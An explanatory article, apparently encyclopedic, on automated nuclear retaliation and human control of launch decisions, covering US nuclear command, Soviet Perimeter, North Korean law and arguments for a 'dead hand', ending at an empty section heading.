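# Automated Nuclear Deterrence and Human-on-the-Loop Command: Doctrine, Control and Law

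## Where a human stands in nuclear command

Automated nuclear deterrence aims to deter attack by threatening retaliation that a machine would carry out, wholly or partly, once set conditions were met. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an official term of doctrine. In ordinary nuclear command, no weapon is launched until someone with authority orders it, whereas under automated retaliation a launch sequence can begin by itself, and the people watching it have at most a chance to stop it.

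The closest approaches to automated nuclear launch are Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order after the leadership had died, and a 2022 North Korean law that provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the country's command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, in varying words, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The meaning of "human control" depends on where the human is in the launch process and on what the system does if that human doesn't respond.

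### Deterrence and the fear of losing the power to reply

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that retaliation would harm it more than the attack could benefit it. A nuclear state's threat has to remain believable even in the worst case, a surprise attack on the weapons it would use to retaliate. A state that could still retaliate after such an attack has a second-strike capability. Shanahan (2025), a US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that submerged submarines and mobile launchers are the most survivable parts of that capability.

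Surviving weapons are useless without an order to fire them. A decapitation strike is meant to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who could order it or cutting the links that would carry the order. To guard against this, American planners in the Cold War put command posts inside mountains and kept an alternate command post in the air around the clock, according to *On the Precipice*, Hays's (2026) study of US nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists.

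A state can also launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, so that its own missiles leave their silos before the strike arrives. Leaders must then act on sensor data alone, with no explosion to confirm it. They could instead wait for the first detonations, which Hays calls launch under attack, or ride out the whole strike and then choose a response. Hays reports that US plans contain elements of all three options and that Washington deliberately leaves its preference unclear.

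Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. If the American command centres on the ground fail, a senior officer aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. Britain has a similar practice, the "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister leaves submarine captains instructions to follow if all communications are lost. Predelegation and automation both respond to the fear of decapitation. Unlike a fully automated launch, a predelegated one still needs a person to judge at the time that the conditions hold and to act on that judgement.

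### From the sensor to the missile

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems. He distinguishes command, the president's authority over nuclear operations, from the equipment and procedures the president uses to exercise it. NC3 must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

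The American chain of command is the example here because it is well documented in public. Other states organise theirs differently and disclose little. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, states that in China the term refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems.

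Infrared satellites will probably give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack, because they detect the heat of the launch. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the short routes over the pole, and others in Massachusetts and California detect missiles launched from submarines. The system is meant to confirm an attack independently with more than one kind of sensor, since a fault that causes a false reading from a satellite is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way.

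Officers then assess the warning data on the first of a series of scripted conference calls. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff join a missile attack conference, along with Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. Officers can also dismiss a false alarm on these calls. In 1979, a training tape produced a false warning at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, and the officers on the first call did not escalate it to a missile attack conference.

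The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and picks either a prepared option or a plan that staff have adapted to the crisis.

The command centre in the Pentagon then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and sends it over several paths at once. Submarines receive it while submerged, over very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and which aircraft can transmit from long trailing antennas. Crews authenticate the message by comparing it with sealed codes they already hold. The rules require two people to confirm and carry out each critical step, and they divide the necessary knowledge so that no single person has all of it.

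Execution is the last step. Missile crews turn two keys to launch. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead from arming without the right code. Hays notes that designers deliberately made these locks slow to leave time for human oversight. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile once it has left the silo.

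All of this has to fit inside the warning time, which Hays puts at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental missiles. For missiles launched from submarines close to the coast, it may be only a few minutes. The president has only part of that time to decide, because the sensors, the calls and the transmission of the order also take time. Shanahan points out that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate; the pressure to decide within minutes applies above all to launch on warning.

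Parts of the American nuclear command chain are highly automated, but at every link between the alarm and the missile, the process stalls if people do nothing. If a call goes unanswered, the president does not decide, or a crew cannot match the codes, the missiles are not launched.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. The usual reference point is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense (2012) issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The central definition barely changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new edition drops the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person.

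The directive's glossary contains no loop terms. It defines three kinds of weapon system, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches to the popular vocabulary:

- A semi-autonomous system engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is the human in the loop.
- An operator-supervised autonomous system selects and engages targets by itself, but lets operators step in and end the engagement. This is the human on the loop.
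- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Where nobody can override it, the human is out of the loop.

The directive treats supervised systems as a subclass of autonomous ones, so a weapon that acts by itself counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and ready to intervene.

The Pentagon wrote these definitions for weapon systems in general, and they fit nuclear command badly in two ways. First, they classify a system by who selects the target. In a nuclear war plan, people have usually chosen the targets long before any crisis, and the remaining decision is whether and when to fire. The directive lets a semi-autonomous system automate the "timing of when to fire" so long as an operator chose the targets. Under a literal reading, a machine that launched missiles at targets human planners chose years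 earlier could count as having a human in the loop, which nobody worried about automated retaliation would accept.

The directive's veto requirement also fits nuclear weapons badly. It requires that operators of a supervised system be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A sailor can do this with a ship's defensive gun by stopping it between bursts. The directive exempts such systems from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Nobody can disable a nuclear missile after launch, so a supervisor can stop it only in the interval before launch, called the veto window.

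For nuclear command, the definitions have to depend on the launch itself. With a human in the loop, the system does nothing irreversible until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts after activation and no person can intervene. The Arms Control Association defines the terms in much the same way, but warns that states have not agreed on definitions. Su and colleagues add that when governments speak of "human control", some may mean a person in the loop and others a person on it.

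A person can also be in the loop at one step and absent at another. Suppose software sorts the satellite signals, ranks the threat and drafts the options, and a president then approves one of them. The president is in the loop for the decision, but perhaps nobody was in the loop for the judgement that made it look necessary. Shanahan worries about this, and adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. Conversely, an officer might switch on a retaliatory system in a crisis, after full deliberation, and be dead or out of contact when it fires.

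Hardware alone does not determine whether a human is in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each strike. Design and operating procedure put that operator in the loop, and a change of procedure could remove them. The same would be true of a launch system that had an automatic mode but kept it switched off.

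### Fixed rules and machine learning

None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence, and an automated launch system would not need it. Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. A crude retaliatory system could run on one hypothetical instruction to send the launch order if sensors register nuclear explosions on home soil and the line to the high command has been dead for a set time. A few relays and a timer could carry it out. The same inputs always give the same output, so anyone with the design can work out beforehand what the system will do.

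In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many examples, and it adjusts itself until it can classify new cases. This suits tasks for which nobody can write down the rules, such as telling a missile plume from sunlight on cloud. But even the builders may find it hard to explain why the system reached a given result. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, called such systems opaque and brittle, meaning that they could fail badly in conditions only slightly different from those of their training. AI has advanced enormously since 2019, but there are still few nuclear crises to learn from, and Su and colleagues report common concern among experts that this record is too thin to train a system on.

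The older technology is also risky. A fixed rule cannot adjust to a situation its designers did not foresee, and it will carry out its instruction whether the data are good or bad. The Soviet warning system that falsely reported an American missile attack in 1983 was only partly automated and long predates modern AI.

What a person must do before a machine acts is a separate matter from how the machine reaches its output. A simple timer can leave a human on the loop or out of it, and an advanced model can be part of a chain in which nothing happens without a president's order. Most systems in the history of automated nuclear deterrence used no AI. As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems almost certain. That assessment is in some tension with testimony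 he quotes from March 2025, in which the head of US Strategic Command told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making. How far the two conflict depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the nuclear system.

### What happens if the human does nothing

If the officer does not respond, a system with a human in the loop will not launch, whereas one with a human on the loop will. This default is the central difference between the two arrangements, which could otherwise have identical sensors, missiles, officers and training.

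This matters because an officer may be silent for many reasons other than a decision to stay silent. The officer may be unsure, asleep or dead, or may run out of time during a phone call. The officer may also decide in time, but the signal may never arrive.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a machine reports an attack and one person has to respond. The person judges correctly whether the attack is real 95% of the time, decides in time 80% of the time, and gets the signal through 95% of the time. Assume these chances are independent of one another and the same under both arrangements.

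In a false alarm with a human in the loop, a mistaken launch happens only if the person misjudges the alarm, acts in time and gets the order through. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 3.8%. With a human on the loop, the launch goes ahead unless the person judges correctly, acts in time and gets the veto through. The probability of all three is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 72.2%, so 27.8% of false alarms end in a nuclear launch.

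In a real attack, the same numbers favour having the human on the loop. Retaliation goes ahead in 72.2% of cases with the human in the loop, because it needs a correct judgement, made in time, and a working link. With the human on the loop it goes ahead in 96.2% of cases, because only a mistaken veto that arrives in time can stop it.

| Invented figures | False alarm: mistaken launch | Real attack: retaliation goes out |
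|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 3.8% | 72.2% |
| Human on the loop | 27.8% | 96.2% |

Moving the human makes one failure less likely and the other more likely, by 24 percentage points in each column. The changes are equal because both come from the cases in which no timely signal arrives from the person and the default decides. A timely signal, right or wrong, has a 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, chance of arriving, and both arrangements obey it, so they differ only in the remaining 24% of cases.

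Better judgement therefore helps a supervisor less than one might expect. If the person in the example never misjudged an alarm, mistaken launches under in-the-loop control would fall to zero, but under on-the-loop control they would fall only from 27.8% to 24%, because even a perfect judgement can't stop a launch if it comes too late. Time matters far more. If the chance of deciding in time were halved to 40%, mistaken launches with a human on the loop would rise to 63.9% of false alarms. With a human in the loop they would drop to 1.9%, but retaliation would go out in only 36.1% of real attacks.

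Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often each kind of alarm occurs and how bad each failure is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 99 alarms in 100 are false. Moving the human from in the loop to on the loop would then add about 24 mistaken launches per hundred alarms, in exchange for a 24-point better chance of answering the one real attack. In practice, a mistaken launch would end the series early. The arithmetic also leaves out a large consideration, which is whether more certain retaliation would make the real attack less likely.

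It also makes both arrangements look better than they are by assuming that the person's chance of sending a timely signal is constant. An enemy who has attacked will try to kill the decision-maker and cut the link, so that chance is likely to be lowest when a state wants to retaliate. If no signal can arrive, a force with a human in the loop never fires, while a force with a human on the loop always fires, even if the alarm is false and the link has failed for an ordinary reason, such as a broken cable.

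## Systems and laws that come close to automatic retaliation

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, in the 1970s and 1980s. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, uses "Dead Hand" in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) for the whole Soviet approach to retaliating without leaders. Perimeter is one part of that approach, a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders as they fly. Some of the argument over how automatic the system was comes from people using one name for both.

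Little is publicly known about the system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book by Podvig, gives the most detailed description, but its notes cite only a few open publications. The main ones are by Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build Perimeter. Later accounts may agree with one another only because they repeat what these two men wrote.

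### How Perimeter works

A person has to start the sequence. When the early-warning system reports a missile attack, the supreme commander, who is the country's political leader, can issue a "preliminary command". This connects every link of the command network so that it can carry a launch order, and without it a launch is probably impossible. At about the same time, he can authorise the central and reserve command posts to retaliate by themselves if certain conditions are met. Neither step launches a missile, and he could take both earlier, during a crisis, before any warning of an attack.

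The system then checks for nuclear explosions on home territory. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. Using several kinds presumably guards against false alarms from natural causes, since an earthquake would register on a seismometer but not on a radiation detector.

If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment checks whether a communications link to the leadership still works. If it does, the leaders decide whether to retaliate. Yarynich also described a timer that would shut the system down if the link held and no further signs of attack appeared for between 15 minutes and an hour.

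Launch authority passes to a crew in a protected bunker if the link is dead and three conditions have been met: the supreme commander has given his authorisation, the detectors have recorded nuclear explosions inside the country, and the equipment has confirmed that the commander is out of contact. The crew can then order a launch with its own codes.

Perimeter sends the launch order by rocket because an attack may have destroyed the cables and radio stations. Its command rockets carry transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, repeating the launch order and the codes, and missiles in surviving silos can then launch without any action by their local crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Podvig. The United States had a similar system of missile-borne transmitters, the Emergency Rocket Communications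 System, so command rockets alone do not make a system automatic.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a test of the relay on 13 November 1984. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the general staff sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes and allowed the station to act by itself. The station sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and passed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart, which at first looked like an ordinary test.

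The test showed that a launch order could reach a missile with no crew at the receiving end. It is weaker evidence about the earlier step, in which a person or a machine in the bunker turns sensor readings into an order.

### Did a fully automatic version ever enter service?

Blair believed that people had very little to do at that step. He said a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and electronics did everything else, from detecting the explosions and the dead link to assembling and transmitting the order. The Independent reported the next day that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

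Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for its control systems, had gone further the year before. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed him and other Soviet veterans for the Pentagon and published the interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and overpressure would together trigger the command rockets, so that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

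Switching the system on only in a crisis may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee defence official who sat in on the interview, said his department had considered the early 1980s a crisis, "a pre-wartime period", but he did not say that anyone had switched the system on then. In a separate interview, which Rijmenants (2010) summarises, Kataev described sensors that could launch a command missile once leaders had unblocked a central no-fire mechanism.

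Other veterans contradicted them. Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said in 1992 that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, of the Soviet missile industry's main research institute, said that engineers had designed one but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned it down. Surikov said Akhromeyev acted on the advice of Korobushin, who later described the system as real.

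Podvig's chapter supports the denials and describes an automatic version that the planners rejected. Under the original plan, the supreme commander could activate Perimeter at the first warning of an attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless Perimeter's command post received a stop order within a set time. Leaders could cancel after a false alarm, and if they died, retaliation would follow anyway. This plan put a human on the loop in the strict sense, since leaders could veto the launch until the time ran out. The planners dropped it because they feared that the stop order might not work. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed that version, and the rockets launch only when people at a central or reserve command post order it.

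The best evidence for this view is a 1985 document published on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Top commanders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary they had done so. Belyakov was writing for colleagues, not foreign interviewers, and he would hardly have asked for something the country already had. But the document doesn't rule out that engineers built such a system between 1985 and 1992, when Korobushin spoke.

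Podvig's position has become less absolute. In 2006 he wrote under that post that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the command system could in principle run automatically once the leadership had issued the preliminary command, and that this capability already existed in the 1980s. The statements are consistent if the first concerns only the rockets and the second the whole command system, though a reader of the earlier post would not have guessed this. The evidence as a whole suggests that the Soviet Union could connect the sensors directly to the launch order but normally kept a crew between them. Korobushin's testimony is the main reason to doubt this conclusion.

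It is also uncertain how much of a safeguard the crew provides. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the bunker officers were "the so-called human firewall". Some people he consulted expected the officers to deliberate, while others thought that soldiers drilled to obey would release the rockets without hesitation. Podvig asks whether it matters if an officer turns a key on seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the circuit. It matters in one case, when the officer sees the light but doesn't believe it, because the officer can then prevent the launch by doing nothing.

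That makes Perimeter, with its crew, hard to place on the usual scale. Losing contact with the leaders helps bring about a launch, because it is one of the conditions for bypassing them, but the bunker crew must still act for a launch to happen. Nobody at the silos needs to act. The description by RAND, an American research institute, of an automated system that needs no "real-time commands from national leadership" is accurate about the leaders but omits the crew.

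### The bunker in the Urals

In September 2026, news reports claimed that Russia had brought the system back. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million procurement documents that the Danish outlet had collected from a public database. Danwatch worked with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group whose own story did not describe the system as reactivated. The documents concern Object 1335, a command bunker inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the bunker and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

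The purchases prove that there was a large construction project, but the journalists relied on articles by Russian officers for evidence of the bunker's purpose. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises these articles. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental duty at the site. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

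Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. He reads a poster found by the Dossier Center, which shows the history of the military unit that runs the site, as proof that the bunker had been operating for years. The bunker is one of several reserve command posts, some of them airborne. Khalin has written that the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode", but Podvig considers this an old capability.

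An officer who helped with the upgrade has stated that an automatic mode exists, but nobody has shown that Russia uses it. The procurement records cannot show this because they list cable and concrete, not operating rules. Political statements have not revealed how the system is set either. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. In 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

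Podvig worries more about an earlier step, the assessment of warning data before the preliminary command. A chapter of his book describes how this assessment could happen without people. Duty officers would normally have to confirm a satellite's attack signal, but the signal might go straight to the highest command levels if the number of indications passed a set minimum.

### American predelegation

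Blair thought the United States had its own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. By his account, such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. He presumed they still existed in 1993 but gave no evidence for the later years.

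These are nearly the same conditions that transfer authority to the crew in Perimeter's bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Dead Hand as an example of delegating nuclear authority to lower-level commanders. The main difference is who checks the conditions. In the Soviet system, equipment registers the explosions and the loss of communications, and then the crew acts. Under American predelegation, an officer had to conclude from whatever reports were available that Washington was gone and that a nuclear war had begun. The officer could wait, try another radio or decide that the evidence was too weak, and there was no launch if he did nothing.

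One danger of predelegation is that an officer with authority to launch might do so when he shouldn't. Codes would not necessarily have prevented this. Blair wrote that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack and did not have to get them from their presidents.

### Launch on warning

Unlike predelegation, launch on warning leaves the decision with the national leader, but it allows only minutes to make it. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest way to retaliate. American officials have usually played the option down in favour of retaliating after an attack, but they have not given it up. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) sees no reason to think that either Washington or Moscow has.

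Korobushin's figures show how tight the schedule was. Soviet satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders treated the attack as confirmed only after radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. The leaders might need 10 minutes to decide. Sending the order to every launch site took 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about 60 seconds to get ready. That left less than three minutes to spare, which Korobushin called "more than enough".

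Sources disagree on whether Soviet leaders ever intended to launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the whole Soviet command system as built on that principle. Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades in the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, told Podvig that commanders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) published Khromov's handwritten notes. Korobushin, however, said that his main aim had been to launch as soon as the sensors detected enemy missiles. Both men used the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy* for the strike they had in mind, but evidently meant different things by it.

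Soviet geography makes Khromov's version more plausible. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union could not count on detecting an attack with two independent kinds of sensor, so its designers could not assume that leaders would have time to decide before the first warheads landed. The preliminary command gave leaders a reversible step to take in those minutes. But the design allowed leaders to wait but did not require it, and Korobushin's missiles, with their 60-second readiness, were evidently meant for a faster response. What Russia would do today is unknown. Putin has described a scenario that resembles launch on warning, though Podvig doubts that the basic principles have changed.

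Automation also kept the Soviet supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone. The commander could not send the launch order and its codes until the early-warning system had issued a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, staff at the central command post would have had to generate that signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

### North Korea's 2022 law

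North Korea is the only state in this comparison whose published nuclear law contains the word "automatically". Its Supreme People's Assembly passed the law unanimously on 8 September 2022, according to *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (IFANS, 2022), a paper from a South Korean government research institute. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands and controls the nuclear forces, a nuclear strike on the attackers must follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan drawn up beforehand. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as a warning to South Korea and the United States, which have rehearsed strikes on the North's leadership, that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

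On paper, the North Korean clause sets a far lower threshold than Perimeter does. Perimeter's bunker crew can launch only after nuclear explosions on home soil and lost contact with the leadership. The North Korean clause requires only an attack that puts the command system in danger, and the attack need not be nuclear. A conventional missile aimed at a headquarters in Pyongyang could meet that condition.

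Another clause keeps people involved. It provides for a state nuclear forces command organisation, whose members Kim appoints and which "shall assist" him "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". The law does not specify how this organisation can assist with a decision if the strike is automatic.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis written soon after the law passed, offers a way to read the two clauses together. Its writers had just finished a study of how North Korea could keep its weapons usable if Kim died or lost contact with his forces. They described five models:

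- In an automatic model, Kim prepares a pre-recorded or pre-programmed order and gives it to his commanders when he fears that an attack may remove him. He never shares his authority, but an enemy gains a strong reason to aim at him personally.
- In a devolution model, authority passes down a line of succession. The successor needs training and a separate command centre, and might be able to end the war before it grew. He might also decide not to retaliate in order to survive, and naming him could create a rival to Kim.
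- In a delegation model, Kim decides to use nuclear weapons and leaves part of the execution to the military. The difficulty is timing, since he could die before giving the order, or give it too early out of fear and lose control of the crisis.
- In a pre-delegation model, the military receives launch authority in advance, on condition that Kim is incapacitated or out of contact. This keeps the forces most ready to fire, and it also carries a greater risk of a mistaken launch by officers who do not know what is going on.
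- In a hybrid model, the rules differ by weapon. Selected units might receive authority over short-range weapons, while Kim keeps control of missiles that can reach Japan, Guam or the United States.

The 38 North analysts class the law as largely "automatic" because it gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons and they found nothing in it to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor. Another reason is that it drops the 2013 law's reference to his military title, which may be a sign that he does not want generals to have a larger role. They expect an order prepared in advance for available weapons to be fired from set sites at set targets, which surviving officials would pass on without reconsidering.

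Retaliation is "automatic" here in the sense that Kim decides in advance and nobody decides again. People may still have to carry the order to the launch units and fire the missiles, and the analysts write that the command-body clause points to "humans in the loop". So the law is not evidence that North Korea has built anything like Perimeter's sensors and rockets. If North Korea relies on officers with sealed orders, an officer who does nothing will stop his part of the strike, whatever the law requires. The analysts also doubt that the arrangement would deter much if enemies thought it would break down in a war.

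### The 2026 constitution

According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), Article 89 of North Korea's new constitution, the provision on nuclear command, gives Kim the option of delegating a nuclear counterstrike to the nuclear command body. Press reports in May 2026 wrongly claimed that the constitution mandated an automatic nuclear strike. The word "automatically" comes from the 2022 law.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) includes a translation of the article. Under it, the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. Elsewhere in the analysis, the wording is that Kim "should" delegate, which would be closer to a duty, but the translated article and 38 North both use "may".

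Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. The *Quick Take* says it is highly probable that nothing has changed and that the 2022 law already delegated authority, but the earlier 38 North analysis found no such transfer in the law. The published wording supports that analysis, because the 2022 clause relies on a plan and gives nobody authority to decide in Kim's place. However, North Korea's secret war plans may have included delegation all along.

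If Kim did delegate launch authority, the result would be less automatic than the 2022 clause, because the group of people holding that authority would have to choose to use it. It is not publicly known how this option fits with the older instruction to strike "automatically and immediately". Davenport doubts that the 2022 law would bind the leadership, since a largely symbolic legislature passed it.

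### The arrangements side by side

The table separates the crewed Perimeter system from the version Soviet planners rejected and from the automatic mode Korobushin described. The North Korean entries follow the published wording, which may differ from practice.

| Arrangement | What triggers the launch | Who can stop it | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a bunker crew | Advance authorisation, nuclear explosions and a dead link to the leaders, then an order from the crew | The leaders while the link works; after that, the crew | Silence from the leaders passes the decision to the crew; silence from the crew means no launch |
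| Perimeter's rejected design | Activation by the supreme commander, then a timer | The leadership, if a stop order arrives in time | Launch |
| Automatic mode, as Korobushin described it (use in service disputed) | Activation in a crisis, then sensors | The leaders, by leaving it off; no later veto is known | Launch, once the sensors register an attack |
| US predelegation in the Cold War | A commander's order after lost contact and signs of nuclear explosions | The commander | No launch |
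| Launch on warning | The national leader's order, based on sensor data | The leader, until the missiles leave | No launch |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the command system, under a plan decided in advance | Unclear; possibly the command body | Launch |
| Article 89 of North Korea's 2026 constitution | An order from Kim, or from the command body if he has delegated authority | Whoever holds the authority | No launch, unless the 2022 clause applies |

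## The case for automating retaliation

Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The best-known exceptions are two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argue that a president may soon have no time to judge whether to launch. They do not claim that a computer would judge better than a president.

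### Too little time to decide

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, which makes them hard for radar to find. Glide vehicles such as Russia's Avangard manoeuvre in flight, which can make their target unclear until the last few seconds.

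The American command system has to detect an attack, let the president decide, and direct the forces to respond. Better satellites and radios can speed up detection and transmission, but they can't make the president think faster. If the whole process takes longer than the missiles' flight, the order may never go out, and an enemy who knows this may conclude that a surprise attack would work.

Lowther and McGiffin would therefore have the president choose responses in peacetime. If an attack came, software would detect it, pick the matching response and send the order. Lowther (2019) described this in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* as changing the sequence from detect-decide-direct to decide-detect-direct.

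Lowther and McGiffin were less sure of automated retaliation than their title suggests. They listed it last of four options and wrote that they were mainly concerned about the shrinking time to react, not which option Washington chose. The United States could instead build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving its land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place fast-arriving missiles near its adversaries, so that they too had only minutes to react and might prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three. Absorbing an attack means accepting many American deaths, striking first is "antithetical to American values", and arms control fails if one power refuses to take part. A machine that only retaliates can look restrained compared with a policy of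 pre-emptive nuclear strikes.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the design in more detail. A newly elected president would work through possible enemy first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, select the closest match among the president's chosen responses and authorise it by itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. Oleg Belyakov proposed something close to this in Moscow in 1985. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would have to produce the same reading of the sensor data, and a person would step in if they did not.

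Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might choose a nuclear option for the first time during a real attack, with less than ten minutes to decide. A president who had already thought through the scenarios would probably choose better. But the proposal's manual mode provides that benefit while keeping a human in the loop, so the case for automatic mode has to rest on attacks in which the president can't respond in time, or at all.

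Lowther and McGiffin also maintain that their design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority", because the president has chosen every response. That is only partly true, because in automatic mode software would still determine that an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. Some scenario will always be the closest match, even for an attack nobody had imagined. Lowther and McGiffin describe no veto, though a president could presumably switch back to manual mode, so the human would be on the loop at most.

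Lowther complained that critics had turned the 2019 article into a straw man. He thought they expected AI to be perfect while excusing human mistakes caused by stress, bias and groupthink. He wrote that layers of safeguards had prevented nuclear mistakes in the past and would have to do the same for AI. His point about error rates is fair, but a person who froze in automatic mode could not prevent a launch, whereas freezing in the present American system does not cause one.

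### Taking the pressure off leaders

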